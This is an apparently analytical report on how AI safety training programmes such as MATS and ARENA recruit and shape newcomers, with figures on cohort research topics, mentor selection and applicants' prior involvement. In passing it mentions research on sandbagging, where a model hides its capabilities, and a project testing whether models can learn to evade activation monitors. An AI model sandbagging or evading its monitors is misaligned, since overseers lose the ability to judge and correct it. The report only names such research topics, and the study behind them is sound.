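Two former mentees show how far a newcomer can get. Arthur Conmy, who came through MATS, runs Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team. Joseph Bloom, who has a double degree in computational biology and statistics, had Nanda as his mentor in the programme's fifth cohort. According to MATS, he had maintained TransformerLens and wrote the SAELens library, and his team has since published on sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Both men also helped write the 2025 review of the field's open problems, which has 29 authors.

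### What people say about their own path

Stories like these show that people can go from a first project to a senior job, but they leave out people who started the same way and stopped, since few of them write about it. First-person accounts are more useful when they give the order of events, and most useful when the writer names something specific they would have done instead.

*The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer's notes on where to contribute, credits Nanda's writing, conversations with several professors at Yale and independent reading. The newcomer chose to study whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted as a guide to how it reached its answer. Nanda clearly influenced that choice, but the notes don't show whether the newcomer would have worked on AI safety without him. With several professors to talk to, the newcomer had other ways into research.

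Thomas Larsen, now at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, told MATS that without the programme he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty that some alignment researchers study. He estimated that he learned more than three times as fast in the programme. If he is right, MATS sped him up and changed his direction, but he was already on his way into alignment. His account of what he was studying at the time is much easier to trust than his estimate of the speed, which relies on a guess about how the year would have gone without MATS.

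Nanda himself also chose to try AI safety before he worked on interpretability. He read about the dangers of AI at about 14, and did internships in finance as a student. After graduating he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but took a year out for three AI safety internships instead, and says he didn't greatly enjoy any of them. Then Chris Olah offered him a job on Anthropic's interpretability team, and he "fell in love with the field". Interpretability didn't bring him into AI safety, but it may well be why he stayed, since he says he couldn't have spent every day on work he didn't enjoy.

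## What did MATS and ARENA cohorts work on, and who chose it?

Nanda took up interpretability when someone offered him a job in it. Newcomers at MATS are in a similar position, because they can only work on what a mentor there will supervise. A cohort's research topics therefore depend on which mentors are available as well as on what newcomers want to study.

In the winter of 2023–24, when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the newest fashion, MATS had 63 scholars (now called fellows). Interpretability filled the first day of their two-day research symposium. It featured in 52% of all the presentations, and mechanistic interpretability featured in 37%. MATS judged mechanistic interpretability over-represented and said it would reduce that share in the next cohort. It wanted more work on evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people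 can't easily check.

One of MATS's worries was that choosing too many mentors with one style of research might accidentally steer the field, since it had about 60 scholars in a cohort and put the whole field at about 500 technical researchers. If all 60 went on to work in AI safety and half of them stayed with interpretability, one cohort would supply 30 interpretability researchers, equal to 6% of the field, and MATS was running two cohorts a year. Some of the 60 were probably among the 500 already, so the field would grow by fewer than 60 people, but its mix of methods could still change quickly.

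### Did interpretability's share fall?

It fell by about two-thirds in a year and a half, then recovered part of the loss.

| Cohort | Scholars or fellows | What the shares count | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | Scholars' research | 44% | 17% | 18% |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | Scholars' research, as planned | 35% | 27% | 17% |
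| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | Scholars, by mentor's field | 23% | 31% | 22% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | Posters | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | Posters | 31% | 24% | 11% |

The rows count different things, so small differences between them mean little. In the first row, 44% is MATS's figure for interpretability's share of scholars' research, while 52% of the same cohort's talks featured it. The second row shows what MATS planned before the summer of 2024. By one mentor's rough count, the share of mentors working on mechanistic interpretability also fell that summer, to 11 of 39 from about 8 of 23 the winter before.

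The cut in interpretability work was clear by the next winter, and MATS describes it as deliberate. Interpretability's share was lowest in the summer of 2025, when MATS (2025) published short abstracts of 71 posters and listed 11 of them (15%) under interpretability. Those 11 posters list 16 authors in a cohort of 98 (16%).

Interpretability then became the largest category again, with 17 of the 54 posters from the winter 2026 cohort, compared with six for evaluations (MATS, 2026). With so few posters, a few mentors can change the shares a lot, so the shift need not mean that MATS changed its priorities. In summer 2025, for example, Nanda and his former mentee Arthur Conmy supervised six of the 11 interpretability posters.

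MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) sorts 34 streams from summer 2026 that do hands-on experiments. A stream is a group in which one or more mentors pursue a shared research agenda. Eight were on interpretability, 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 13 on control and oversight, with one stream counted under both interpretability and control. The analysis leaves out Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately, so it somewhat understates interpretability. Even so, interpretability had roughly a quarter of the experimental streams, well below its share of the research in early 2024.

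### What the label covers

Interpretability work at MATS also changed. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda taught his trainees about SAEs and had them read Anthropic's paper on the technique. Only one of the 71 posters from the summer of 2025 mentions SAEs in its title or abstract. For that project, Lily Sun and Nick Jiang used SAEs to search, group and compare collections of text, rather than to reconstruct a model's computations step by step.

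Some of the other interpretability posters that summer involved little work on models' internals. Atticus Wang used language models to find biases in reward models, apparently without looking inside them. Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan studied which sentences in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, mattered most to the result. They used partly the model's internals and partly its text.

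Fellows in other tracks also used interpretability tools. One evaluations project used probes and steering to find out how a model represents itself. A project in oversight and control tested whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. Counting projects like these as interpretability would raise its share for summer 2025 by a few percentage points.

The winter 2026 category was broad too. It included tests of whether a model's chain of thought can be trusted, work on the personas that models adopt, and a method for checking explanations of circuits. MATS describes Nanda's approach in summer 2026 as using whatever tool suits the problem, including simply reading and editing the chain of thought. The recovery to 31% is therefore weak evidence that newcomers went back to the kind of research popular in 2023. MATS's later categories don't separate mechanistic interpretability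 from the rest, so they can't show how far the original 37% fell, but it probably fell further than the table suggests.

### Mentors come first

MATS chooses mentors before it chooses scholars. For the winter of 2023–24, its executives considered how much each prospective mentor's research would reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and how supporting it would shape the wider field. They then divided the places among the chosen mentors, and an experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a less experienced one got a first. Nanda had ten scholars that winter, more than a third of those working on interpretability.

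A year later MATS brought in outside advisors. In what it calls a "chain of trust", MATS picks the advisors, the advisors rate would-be mentors, the mentors pick scholars, and the scholars often pick their own projects. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but there were only about 80 places. Twelve advisors scored the applicants out of ten. MATS usually accepted those who averaged seven or more, and it took some with scores between five and seven to keep the research varied.

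| Field | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

AI agency covers theories of how ideal agents behave, how they interact and how to align them with one another. Interpretability had the most mentor applicants of any field and the lowest acceptance rate. If MATS had accepted mentors from every field at the same rate, interpretability would have had ten or eleven mentors instead of seven. Its seven mentors took more scholars each than mentors in any other field, which made up some of the difference.

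Prejudice against interpretability is an unlikely explanation, because half of the 12 advisors worked on it. Nanda was one of them, and so was Lee Sharkey, who led the 2025 review of the field's open problems. The advisors may have rated many of the interpretability applicants lower, or MATS may have chosen people from other fields when picking among applicants with middling scores. The published figures don't separate these causes or show which advisor gave which rating, and one reader complained that they were too general for an outsider to check the chain. MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors, with their consent, but didn't publish the scores they gave.

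MATS still had plenty of mentors to choose from after that. It reports that 115 people applied to be mentors for summer 2025 and that the cohort had 57 mentors. Whoever selects the mentors has a great deal of influence over what the next hundred newcomers will study.

### How much fellows decide

Once they arrive, fellows have varying freedom to choose their projects. According to the descriptions MATS published for autumn 2026, fellows in one Google DeepMind stream choose from a list of projects and should not expect to pursue their own ideas. Redwood Research, a non-profit that specialises in AI control, assigns projects by default but will consider proposals. In Anthropic's stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying them out, then state their preferences and receive a project in the second week. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors most commonly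 shaped their scholars' projects without dictating them.

Applicants choose which streams to apply to, so their applications are better evidence of what they want than their eventual projects are. According to MATS, interpretability was the most popular field among both applicants and would-be mentors in early 2024. By the summer of 2026 the other fields had caught up, at least on a simple count. The interpretability streams drew 604 applicants, the capability-evaluation streams 699, and the control and oversight streams 627.

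Those totals come to 1,930, yet only about 600 people reached that stage through the main scoring for experimental research, according to MATS's (2026) analysis of its fellow selection. Some applicants came from other tracks, but many people must have applied to two or three kinds of stream. They had little reason not to, since MATS didn't limit how many streams a person could try. For someone who applied to all three kinds, the offer of a place determined which method they would work on.

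Interpretability may still have been the most popular area relative to the number of places. Its eight streams attracted almost as many applicants as the 13 in control and oversight. Mentors put only 6.8% of interpretability applicants on their ranked lists, compared with 8.6% for capability evaluations and 9.4% for control and oversight. Segerie had found MATS's interpretability streams unusually competitive in 2023, and three years later they were still somewhat more competitive than the main alternatives.

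The interpretability mentors also favored mathematical skill more than mentors in control and oversight or capability evaluations did. MATS fitted a logistic regression, which relates an applicant's scores to the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, here a place on at least one ranked list. For interpretability, the coefficient on the mathematics score was 1.16, so an applicant who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics than another, with all other scores equal, had about 3.2 (e^1.16) times the odds of being ranked. The coefficient was only 0.15 for control and oversight, and slightly negative for capability evaluations.

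The interpretability figure is based on at most 41 successful applicants, so its exact size is uncertain, but it still differs strikingly from MATS's own scoring. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) recounts that each stream reviewed its own applicants until 2025. Summer 2026 was the first time MATS ran the whole initial review centrally. Mathematics made up 7% of the central score for experimental research, which decided who could apply to streams. Interpretability mentors then chose from the applicants who passed, and seem to have given mathematics far more weight.

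Suppose Ruth, the bank engineer, applied that summer because an interpretability tutorial had caught her interest. She programs well but hasn't done much mathematics since school. No interpretability mentor ranks her, but a control stream does, and she spends three months building monitors for coding agents. MATS's records would count her under control, although interpretability brought her to the programme. Another applicant might care only about getting into AI safety and take an interpretability place because it was the one on offer. He would be counted under interpretability, although it played no part in recruiting him. We can't tell these two cases apart from a cohort's research mix, so a fall in interpretability's share doesn't show that it was recruiting fewer newcomers.

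### Methods that came out of MATS

The programme also influenced the method. In early 2024, MATS asked its mentors for the biggest thing that had happened because they mentored there. One named "the whole line of steering vectors" and the maze research from MATS 3.0, the winter 2022–23 cohort. The mentor probably meant *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a March 2023 post that LessWrong's *MATS Program* page lists among the programme's work.

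The network in that post moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. The researchers recorded its activations in a maze with the cheese and without it, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference while the network was running, the mouse largely ignored the cheese. Steering a language model uses the same arithmetic, with pairs of prompts in place of pairs of mazes.

MATS's shard theory stream, which studies how training gives rise to a model's values, still lists steering vectors among the methods it has created. This slightly overstates its role, because Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already extracted what they called steering vectors from a language model in 2022. The mentor might also have done the maze research with other collaborators without MATS. More plausibly, MATS scholars helped make steering a method that many people in AI safety used. By the summer of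 2025, fellows in Nanda's stream were using it to make models behave as they would outside a test.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar connection to MATS. The programme lists *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a 2023 paper, among its projects, and Joseph Bloom, who wrote the SAELens library, is an alumnus. SAEs would very likely have become popular without MATS, since Anthropic published its own results the same year, but the programme produced some of the early evidence for them.

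This makes the programme effect harder to separate from the method effect. A student who had never heard of MATS and first came to AI safety through a steering tutorial in 2025 counts towards the method effect. But if MATS scholars helped make steering popular, the programme helped recruit her too. Comparing applicants who narrowly got into MATS with those who narrowly missed out would not detect this influence.

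### What ARENA taught

At ARENA, the staff choose what to teach and the participants choose a final project. In 2023, the second version of the course, ARENA 2.0, had chapters on deep learning basics, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and training large models. Most of this was general machine learning, which a company could have taught its engineers. Interpretability was the only field of safety research with a chapter built around it.

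Segerie's figure of 14 interpretability projects out of 16 is what one would expect from the timetable. Participants chose freely, but they had just spent days on guided interpretability exercises and had no comparable preparation for evaluations or control. A short final project also favours topics for which participants already have working code. The figure may also reflect real enthusiasm for interpretability, and some participants probably applied because of it.

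The course later became more varied. ARENA 4.0, in the autumn of 2024, gave evaluations their own week, alongside weeks on the basics, interpretability and reinforcement learning, and a final week for projects. Interpretability still has the largest chapter, with just over a third of the exercise sets that Kaieda counted. Participants in London can't do every set in the course's 25 working days, some of which go to projects, so this share is only a rough guide to how they spend their time.

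ARENA prefers to teach active areas of research, which helps explain why sparse autoencoders are missing from the October 2026 outline. The course therefore follows the researchers who are publishing at the time, and MATS mentors and their fellows are prominent among them.

MATS mentors' choices also affect the ARENA participants who go on to MATS. A participant who did an interpretability project in London in summer 2023 and joined MATS in winter 2024–25 would have found more places in oversight and control than in interpretability.

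## Were the entrants new to AI safety when they arrived?

We can't tell from a newcomer's research topic how long they have been interested in AI safety. A count of new interpretability researchers can include people who had worried about AI for years but lacked a method for doing anything about it, as well as engineers and scientists who had never worked on AI safety or interpretability. It can also include academics who had long studied the insides of language models and began using a new name for that work.

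The claim that the method brought new people into AI safety depends mostly on the engineers and scientists. The academics may never have joined the field. The third group was already worried about AI before encountering the method, though some of them might not have started working on safety without it.

### People who were already committed

MATS recruited mainly among people who already knew the arguments about AI risk. In 2023 critics complained that training programmes were growing the field too fast. MATS replied that it advertised mostly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on specialist job boards, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and many of them worry about AI.) It also required the background knowledge taught in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and described this as a deliberate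 barrier to entry.

MATS concluded that its scholars "generally come from AI safety and EA [effective altruism] communities". It based this on 381 answers to "How did you hear about us?" on an interest form for summer 2023. The respondents were not yet scholars, and they were describing how they had heard of MATS, not of AI safety. Still, someone who finds a fellowship through an AI safety Slack group is unlikely to be new to the subject. MATS tried to reach a wider audience that summer through Twitter and through the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, but had yet to see many applicants from either.

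MATS (2025) still described its ideal applicant as someone who understood the field as well as a graduate of the introductory alignment course. People without that knowledge could get in, but they had to take the course before they started. For autumn 2026, MATS called prior experience in AI safety helpful but not required. It still suggested that applicants strengthen their applications through research programmes such as SPAR, and bootcamps such as ARENA and ML4Good. Fellows who follow that advice will have spent weeks or months in AI safety before joining MATS.

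Mentors also rated the scholars they chose as fairly committed to reducing AI risk. MATS reports that in the winter of 2023–24, mentors gave the median scholar 8 out of 10 for this motivation and 85% of scholars at least a 6. A 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. Some scholars may have become more committed during the programme, so the ratings are weaker evidence of how committed they were on arrival.

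Before the course began, ARENA asked its January 2026 cohort to rate their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them and their skill in mechanistic interpretability. It reported averages of 8.3 out of 10 for confidence and 3.7 for skill. The averages for the next cohort, in May, were 7.4 and 3.7. The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning, but most participants were clearly much newer to the method than to the idea of working on AI safety.

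### The people who applied to MATS in 2026

The most detailed figures on prior involvement come from 31 analyses of MATS's selection process, dated 10 May 2026, including the one on interpretability mentors' preference for mathematical skill. The website that hosts them is separate from MATS's own and names no author, but they very probably come from MATS staff, because they use application records and mentor evaluations that an outsider wouldn't have. One of them, *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, also describes a labelling step as "Sanyu-side", and the MATS staff page lists a Sanyu who runs the application process. The analyses were written to help plan the next cohort and are best read as internal working papers.

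The application form had a question about how long applicants had been involved in AI safety or security. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* covers 2,203 applicants but has a usable answer for only 1,235 of them. The analysis dropped answers longer than 80 characters, so the other 968 may include people with a lot of experience to describe as well as beginners who left the question blank. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* mentions a scale that runs from "No experience" to more than four years. Neither analysis gives the number of applicants at each level, which would best show how many were new to AI safety.

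About 26% of the applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Mentors ranked 86 of these 567 people (15.2%), compared with 102 of the 1,633 first-time applicants (6.2%), so returning applicants made up 46% of the people mentors ranked. Some of them may have been completely new to AI safety when they first applied, but the form didn't record which cohort that was.

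References are another sign of earlier involvement. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants named a referee at an AI safety organisation, but they included 49 (26%) of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked. Some of the 49 had probably also applied to MATS before, so depending on the overlap, between 46% and 71% of the ranked applicants had either applied before or had a referee in the field. The share with any earlier involvement is probably higher, since a first-time applicant could have taken several AI safety courses and still named a professor as referee.

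The selection process also favoured people who already thought about AI risk much as MATS did. Applicants ordered a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each answer by how well it matched a reference ordering. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. A quick reader could learn the expected order in a few evenings, but someone who had followed the debate for years would already know it.

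How long a person had been involved mattered less. If one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't were picked at random, the ranked applicant would have been involved longer about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. So newcomers could get in, and MATS applicants were probably newer to the field than the people it accepted.

### Engineers and scientists

The occupations of ARENA's participants changed a great deal between its two cohorts in the first half of 2026.

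| Occupation on joining | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety work or fellowships | 3 | 8 |
| Effective altruism organising | 1 | – |
| Doctoral students | 7 | 8 |
| Other full-time students | 6 | 2 |
| Software engineers | 7 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 1 |
| Data science | 1 | – |
| Other | 4 | 6 |

The first column adds up to 30, but the cohort had 29 participants, so ARENA may have counted one person twice. The doctoral students in that column include some who had recently finished their doctorates.

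ARENA described a large part of its January cohort as mid-career software engineers hoping to move into AI safety. Of the 26 people who completed the May course, 12 had a PhD or were working towards one, in subjects as distant from AI as epidemiology and particle physics. ARENA attributed the May participants' modest ratings of their own skills partly to the number of doctoral candidates from outside AI safety.

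These people support the recruitment claim only if they were new to AI safety, and a job title doesn't show when a person became interested. ARENA selects applicants partly on how likely they are to work in AI safety rather than in general AI development. It also advertises in narrow channels to reach people who already know something about the subject, and it says it is not "a true entry-level AI safety programme". Some of the January participants said they had never before been in a place where they didn't feel alone in their interest in AI safety, so they had already been interested for some time.

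Six of the 26 people in the later cohort had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up before the course began. These six may overlap with the eight who came from AI safety work or fellowships, so between eight and 14 people (31% to 54% of the cohort) were already in the field or about to enter it. They can't be counted as people who entered AI safety in 2026 because of ARENA or any method it taught.

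MATS publishes more about scholars' degrees than about their jobs. Of the 60 scholars in the summer of 2023, 13% had a PhD, 10% were in a PhD programme and 10% were in a master's programme, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*. Only 30% were students of any kind. The next cohort was more academic. According to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 28% of scholars had a PhD or were working towards one, and almost half were students.

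It is unclear how many of these people were new even to machine learning. In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key point of entry for interpretability researchers from outside machine learning. But MATS said in 2023 that mentors generally chose people who already worked on AI or machine learning, and that others were outliers. MATS knew its own scholars, but it had a reason to stress how many already worked in the field, because it was answering the charge that it sped up AI progress by drawing extra people into AI research. The disagreement may be partly about physics and mathematics students, whom MATS counted among its typical scholars and who could be seen either as outsiders or as people already headed for AI. MATS (2026) told applicants that they didn't need experience in machine learning, and that many successful fellows came from fields such as mathematics, physics, policy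 research and security studies.

The biographies on the MATS staff page are more informative about how people first encountered AI safety, though they describe employees, only a few of whom were once scholars. One staff member turned to AI safety after hearing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton speak in a televised discussion among Nobel laureates. Another did so after reading *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress, and a third started on the path by reading *The Alignment Problem*, a popular book, in 2022. Several came through introductory courses. One research manager, Perusha, clearly encountered interpretability first, becoming interested in it during a PhD in reinforcement learning and then specialising in AI safety through a course, a research camp and hackathons.

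Entry dates can be misleading. Rich, a research manager and former MATS scholar, found AI safety through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours a few months into a physics PhD, and left the PhD in early 2018 to become a software engineer. He took an introductory alignment course in 2024 and a bootcamp in 2025, then joined MATS. A count of entrants would include him as a new arrival in the mid-2020s, although AI safety had changed the course of his career several years earlier.

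Hackathons are the route most open to beginners. Apart advertised an interpretability hackathon in San Francisco to people "completely new to AI safety". An earlier call, *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, suggested that the weekend could be a reader's first experience of the subject. But the organisers posted that call on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers would have known about AI safety for years.

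*Results from the language model hackathon* reports that participants' probability of working in alignment rose by an average of 12.5% after a 44-hour event on language models. People who had already settled on alignment couldn't have contributed much to that increase, so at least some participants were undecided when they arrived. But they stated their intentions at the end of an exciting weekend, which may not have led to careers in alignment, and the event was not about interpretability.

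### Academics and the word "mechanistic"

Researchers were studying the internals of language models before Olah coined the term mechanistic interpretability in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this work back to about 2016, in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. NLP researchers trained probes to find grammatical information in a model's activations, examined what attention heads attended to, and looked for neurons that responded to particular concepts. In 2018 they held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop, which became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

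Olah was working on image recognition at the time. Researchers usually explained image models with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the answer, and he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish the study of circuits from these maps. The contrast made sense for images, but when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, other people in that field were already pursuing much the same goals.

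Saphra and Wiegreffe say the two communities differed more in culture than in method. The newer one shared its findings on forums and at invitation-only workshops, so many academics didn't know it existed. Those who did complained on social media that its members were reinventing old techniques. Activation patching, the method in StefanHex's tutorial, shows how loosely the label "mechanistic" was applied. Nanda's 2022 guide classed the technique as mechanistic and credited it to a paper on editing what a model knows, but classed that paper as not mechanistic. Two other groups had used the technique on neural networks in 2020.

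The newer community had energy and money, and effective altruist charities had given out millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer students, funding and free pizza as reasons why academics in language processing adopted the word "mechanistic". They are partly joking, and they didn't survey the academics about their reasons. Saphra had also published older-style interpretability work by 2019, so she isn't a neutral source on this history. However, the basic chronology is easy to check because the earlier papers and workshops are on record.

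Suppose a professor has trained probes on language models since 2018 and has three PhD students. In 2024 the four of them send their latest paper, which is much like the earlier ones, to a workshop with "mechanistic interpretability" in its name. The workshop then has four more authors and one more paper, but none of the four has changed fields or started to work on AI safety.

Real author lists mix such people with AI safety researchers. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, at least seven of whom gave universities as their affiliations. One of the seven, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, had co-written a 2021 paper on how easily researchers can misread the neurons of a language model. Another, Stephen Casper of MIT, was a MATS mentor in the winter of 2023–24. Atticus Geiger, whose affiliation was not a university, had been among the first to use activation patching. Affiliation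 alone is a poor guide to which group these three people belong in.

Searching for the word "safety" wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a 2026 paper at an ACL conference, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues want interpretability findings to be reliable enough for safety-critical uses such as medical AI and autonomous systems. A researcher could share that aim without ever having encountered the fear of catastrophe that motivates much of AI safety.

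Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by whether their lead authors entered through the alignment community or have close ties to ACL's interpretability community. A count made this way would leave out most of the relabelled work, as well as any academic who took up the label and later came to work on AI safety because of the people she met.

### Interpretability papers as outreach to academics

Some people regard the spread of the label as a success because of academics like her. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan argued that publication is "a form of movement building". If interpretability papers appear regularly at machine-learning conferences, people outside alignment are more likely to notice the field and take an interest. Publication also suits academics, whose careers depend on papers, and gives them a respectable way to work on a subject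 they might otherwise have dismissed as speculation. Some of them have thought the goals of mechanistic interpretability too ambitious, and good published results could change their minds.

Some members of the alignment community opposed publication because they feared that a better understanding of models would help companies build more dangerous ones. A small workshop might win over the same academics at less risk, because its organisers can choose whom to invite. But they can only invite people they already know of, while a conference paper can reach a student nobody in AI safety has heard of.

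For the outreach to work, academics have to notice the papers, take up the research, and then come to care about the risks that motivated it. There is fair evidence for the first two steps. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe described academics adopting the newer community's word and speaking at its meetings. Grants were also available, so the papers may not account for all of this. Many of these academics had also already been doing similar research.

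There is much less evidence for the last step. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe researchers on both sides as motivated by social responsibility, curiosity and the wish to improve their tools. They attribute the concern about catastrophe to many of the mechanistic researchers, not to the academics who joined them. They also expect some researchers to continue interpretability work even if the alignment community abandons it, which suggests that these researchers have reasons for the work that don't depend on AI safety.

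Some individual cases fit the argument better. Jinghua, a research manager at MATS, studied neuroscience, linguistics and speech perception, and sees strong parallels between mechanistic interpretability and the questions she had asked about how brains represent information. According to her biography, these parallels are part of the reason she is committed to AI safety, along with an interest in responsible AI that she developed while managing research grants.

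Outreach seems to have reached few senior academics in the early years. About 10% of MATS scholars in 2023 were postdocs. MATS wanted more, but doubted that the AI safety community was doing enough to reach experienced researchers. Three years later, ARENA reported that many of its participants were doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who hoped to leave academia for AI safety. Interpretability papers may have interested some of them, especially the neuroscientists. But they also made their decisions after several years of headlines about AI, and ARENA had advertised to people who already knew about AI's risks.

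## Would the entrants have come without the programme?

Most people who reached MATS or ARENA already knew about AI risk, so it is less likely that the programmes brought them into the field. The programmes may still have done so, because people can worry about AI for years and do nothing about it. Without his alignment courses, Rich, the former physicist, might have found another way in, or he might still be writing ordinary software. Counting the people a programme brought in means estimating what each of them would have done without it, and most programmes have done this just by asking them.

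### What participants say

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars, when they arrived, to complete a sentence that began "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be". The most common answer, at 24%, was doing alignment research without a mentor. Another 21% said they would have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment, 13% doing alignment research with a mentor, and 13% taking classes.

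MATS wrote in its summary that scholars could give more than one answer, but in the main text it quoted an instruction to pick the category that fitted best. The share who would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway is 37% if each scholar gave one answer, but it could be as low as 24% if some chose both kinds of research.

The technology workers, about 13 of the cohort of 63, were the least likely to have entered the field without the programme. But MATS asked only about a single winter. One of the 13 might have applied again in the summer, and one of the unmentored researchers might have run out of savings and gone back to an ordinary job. Another scholar would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar AI safety programme running in Berkeley at the same time.

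In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. It reported that for 78% of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Because MATS combined the two answers, we can't tell how many people chose the weaker one. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% is presumably a share of that group. That would be about 38 people, or a quarter of the alumni of those programmes.

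Publications are also a poor proxy for careers. The most common kind was a LessWrong post, and someone could truthfully say that their post wouldn't exist without MATS even if they would otherwise have written a different one. Of the respondents, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

In the same survey, 30% said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who examined the field's training programmes in 2026, considers this possibly MATS's most significant finding. She argues that people keen enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. If so, the good results of MATS alumni may be due more to how MATS selected them than to the programme itself.

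Her inference is reasonable, but the answers concern a programme that still offered a mentor, an office and free housing. Someone willing to live on savings for three months under those conditions might not know how to find a mentor alone. The 30% figure is good evidence that these people were motivated, but weaker evidence that they had another way into the field.

A few alumni described larger changes. One said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Another wrote that MATS had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement.

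MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The published answers did not include being brought into AI safety, although respondents may not have had that option. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and suggests reading the results as an upper bound on its impact.

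*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of MATS and similar programmes. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, or seemed likely to do so. When asked to name the four main influences on their careers, a quarter (82) named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Six (2%) named MATS, and seven named one of two bootcamps at Redwood Research.

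The answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was very young. Coefficient Giving also found some of its respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, which probably raised the figures for student groups and advisers. Individual accounts nevertheless suggest that people often became committed before they reached a research programme. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, thinks he needed Harvard's AI safety group before he could seriously consider the work. He applied to MATS later, and it led to his job. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, would probably have entered the field anyway, but says that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster.

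### ARENA's "counterfactual time"

ARENA asked the 28 participants in version 5.0, which ran in spring 2025, how long they would have needed to learn the material equally well on their own. The average answer was 9.3 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. ARENA calls this "counterfactual time", but it doesn't measure whether participants would have entered AI safety research without the programme.

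Participants thought that learning a week's worth of the programme's material on their own would have taken 3.1 weeks for transformers and interpretability, 2.7 weeks for reinforcement learning, 2.2 weeks for the basics of neural networks, and 1.3 weeks for evaluations. On these estimates, each participant saved 5.3 weeks, and the whole cohort saved nearly three years of study.

That is a worthwhile gain in speed, but it assumes that the participants would have studied the material anyway. Ruth, the bank engineer, might estimate the same ten weeks whether she had planned to work through the notebooks that summer or would never have opened them. ARENA saved her some time in the first case and may have changed her career in the second.

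Many in that cohort had already made up their minds. Their average confidence that technical AI safety was right for them was 7.9 out of 10 before the course and 8.4 after it. Eight left with confirmed offers of full-time work in the field, including doctoral places, but most of them had those offers before the course began.

### Tracing people's careers

Two organisations have tried to count the people they brought in. One is BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 18 of the 342 people on its 2022 course were working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. BlueDot later searched for each person online and sent out a survey in January 2024, and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

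BlueDot then checked the original applications of the 105 and found that 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot claims to have accelerated their careers. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. By this count, the course recruited at most about 20 people, or 6% of the class. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest about five times as many.

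The true figure could be higher, because some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans without BlueDot's course. It could also be lower, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the applications and the count, so some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety that year without any course.

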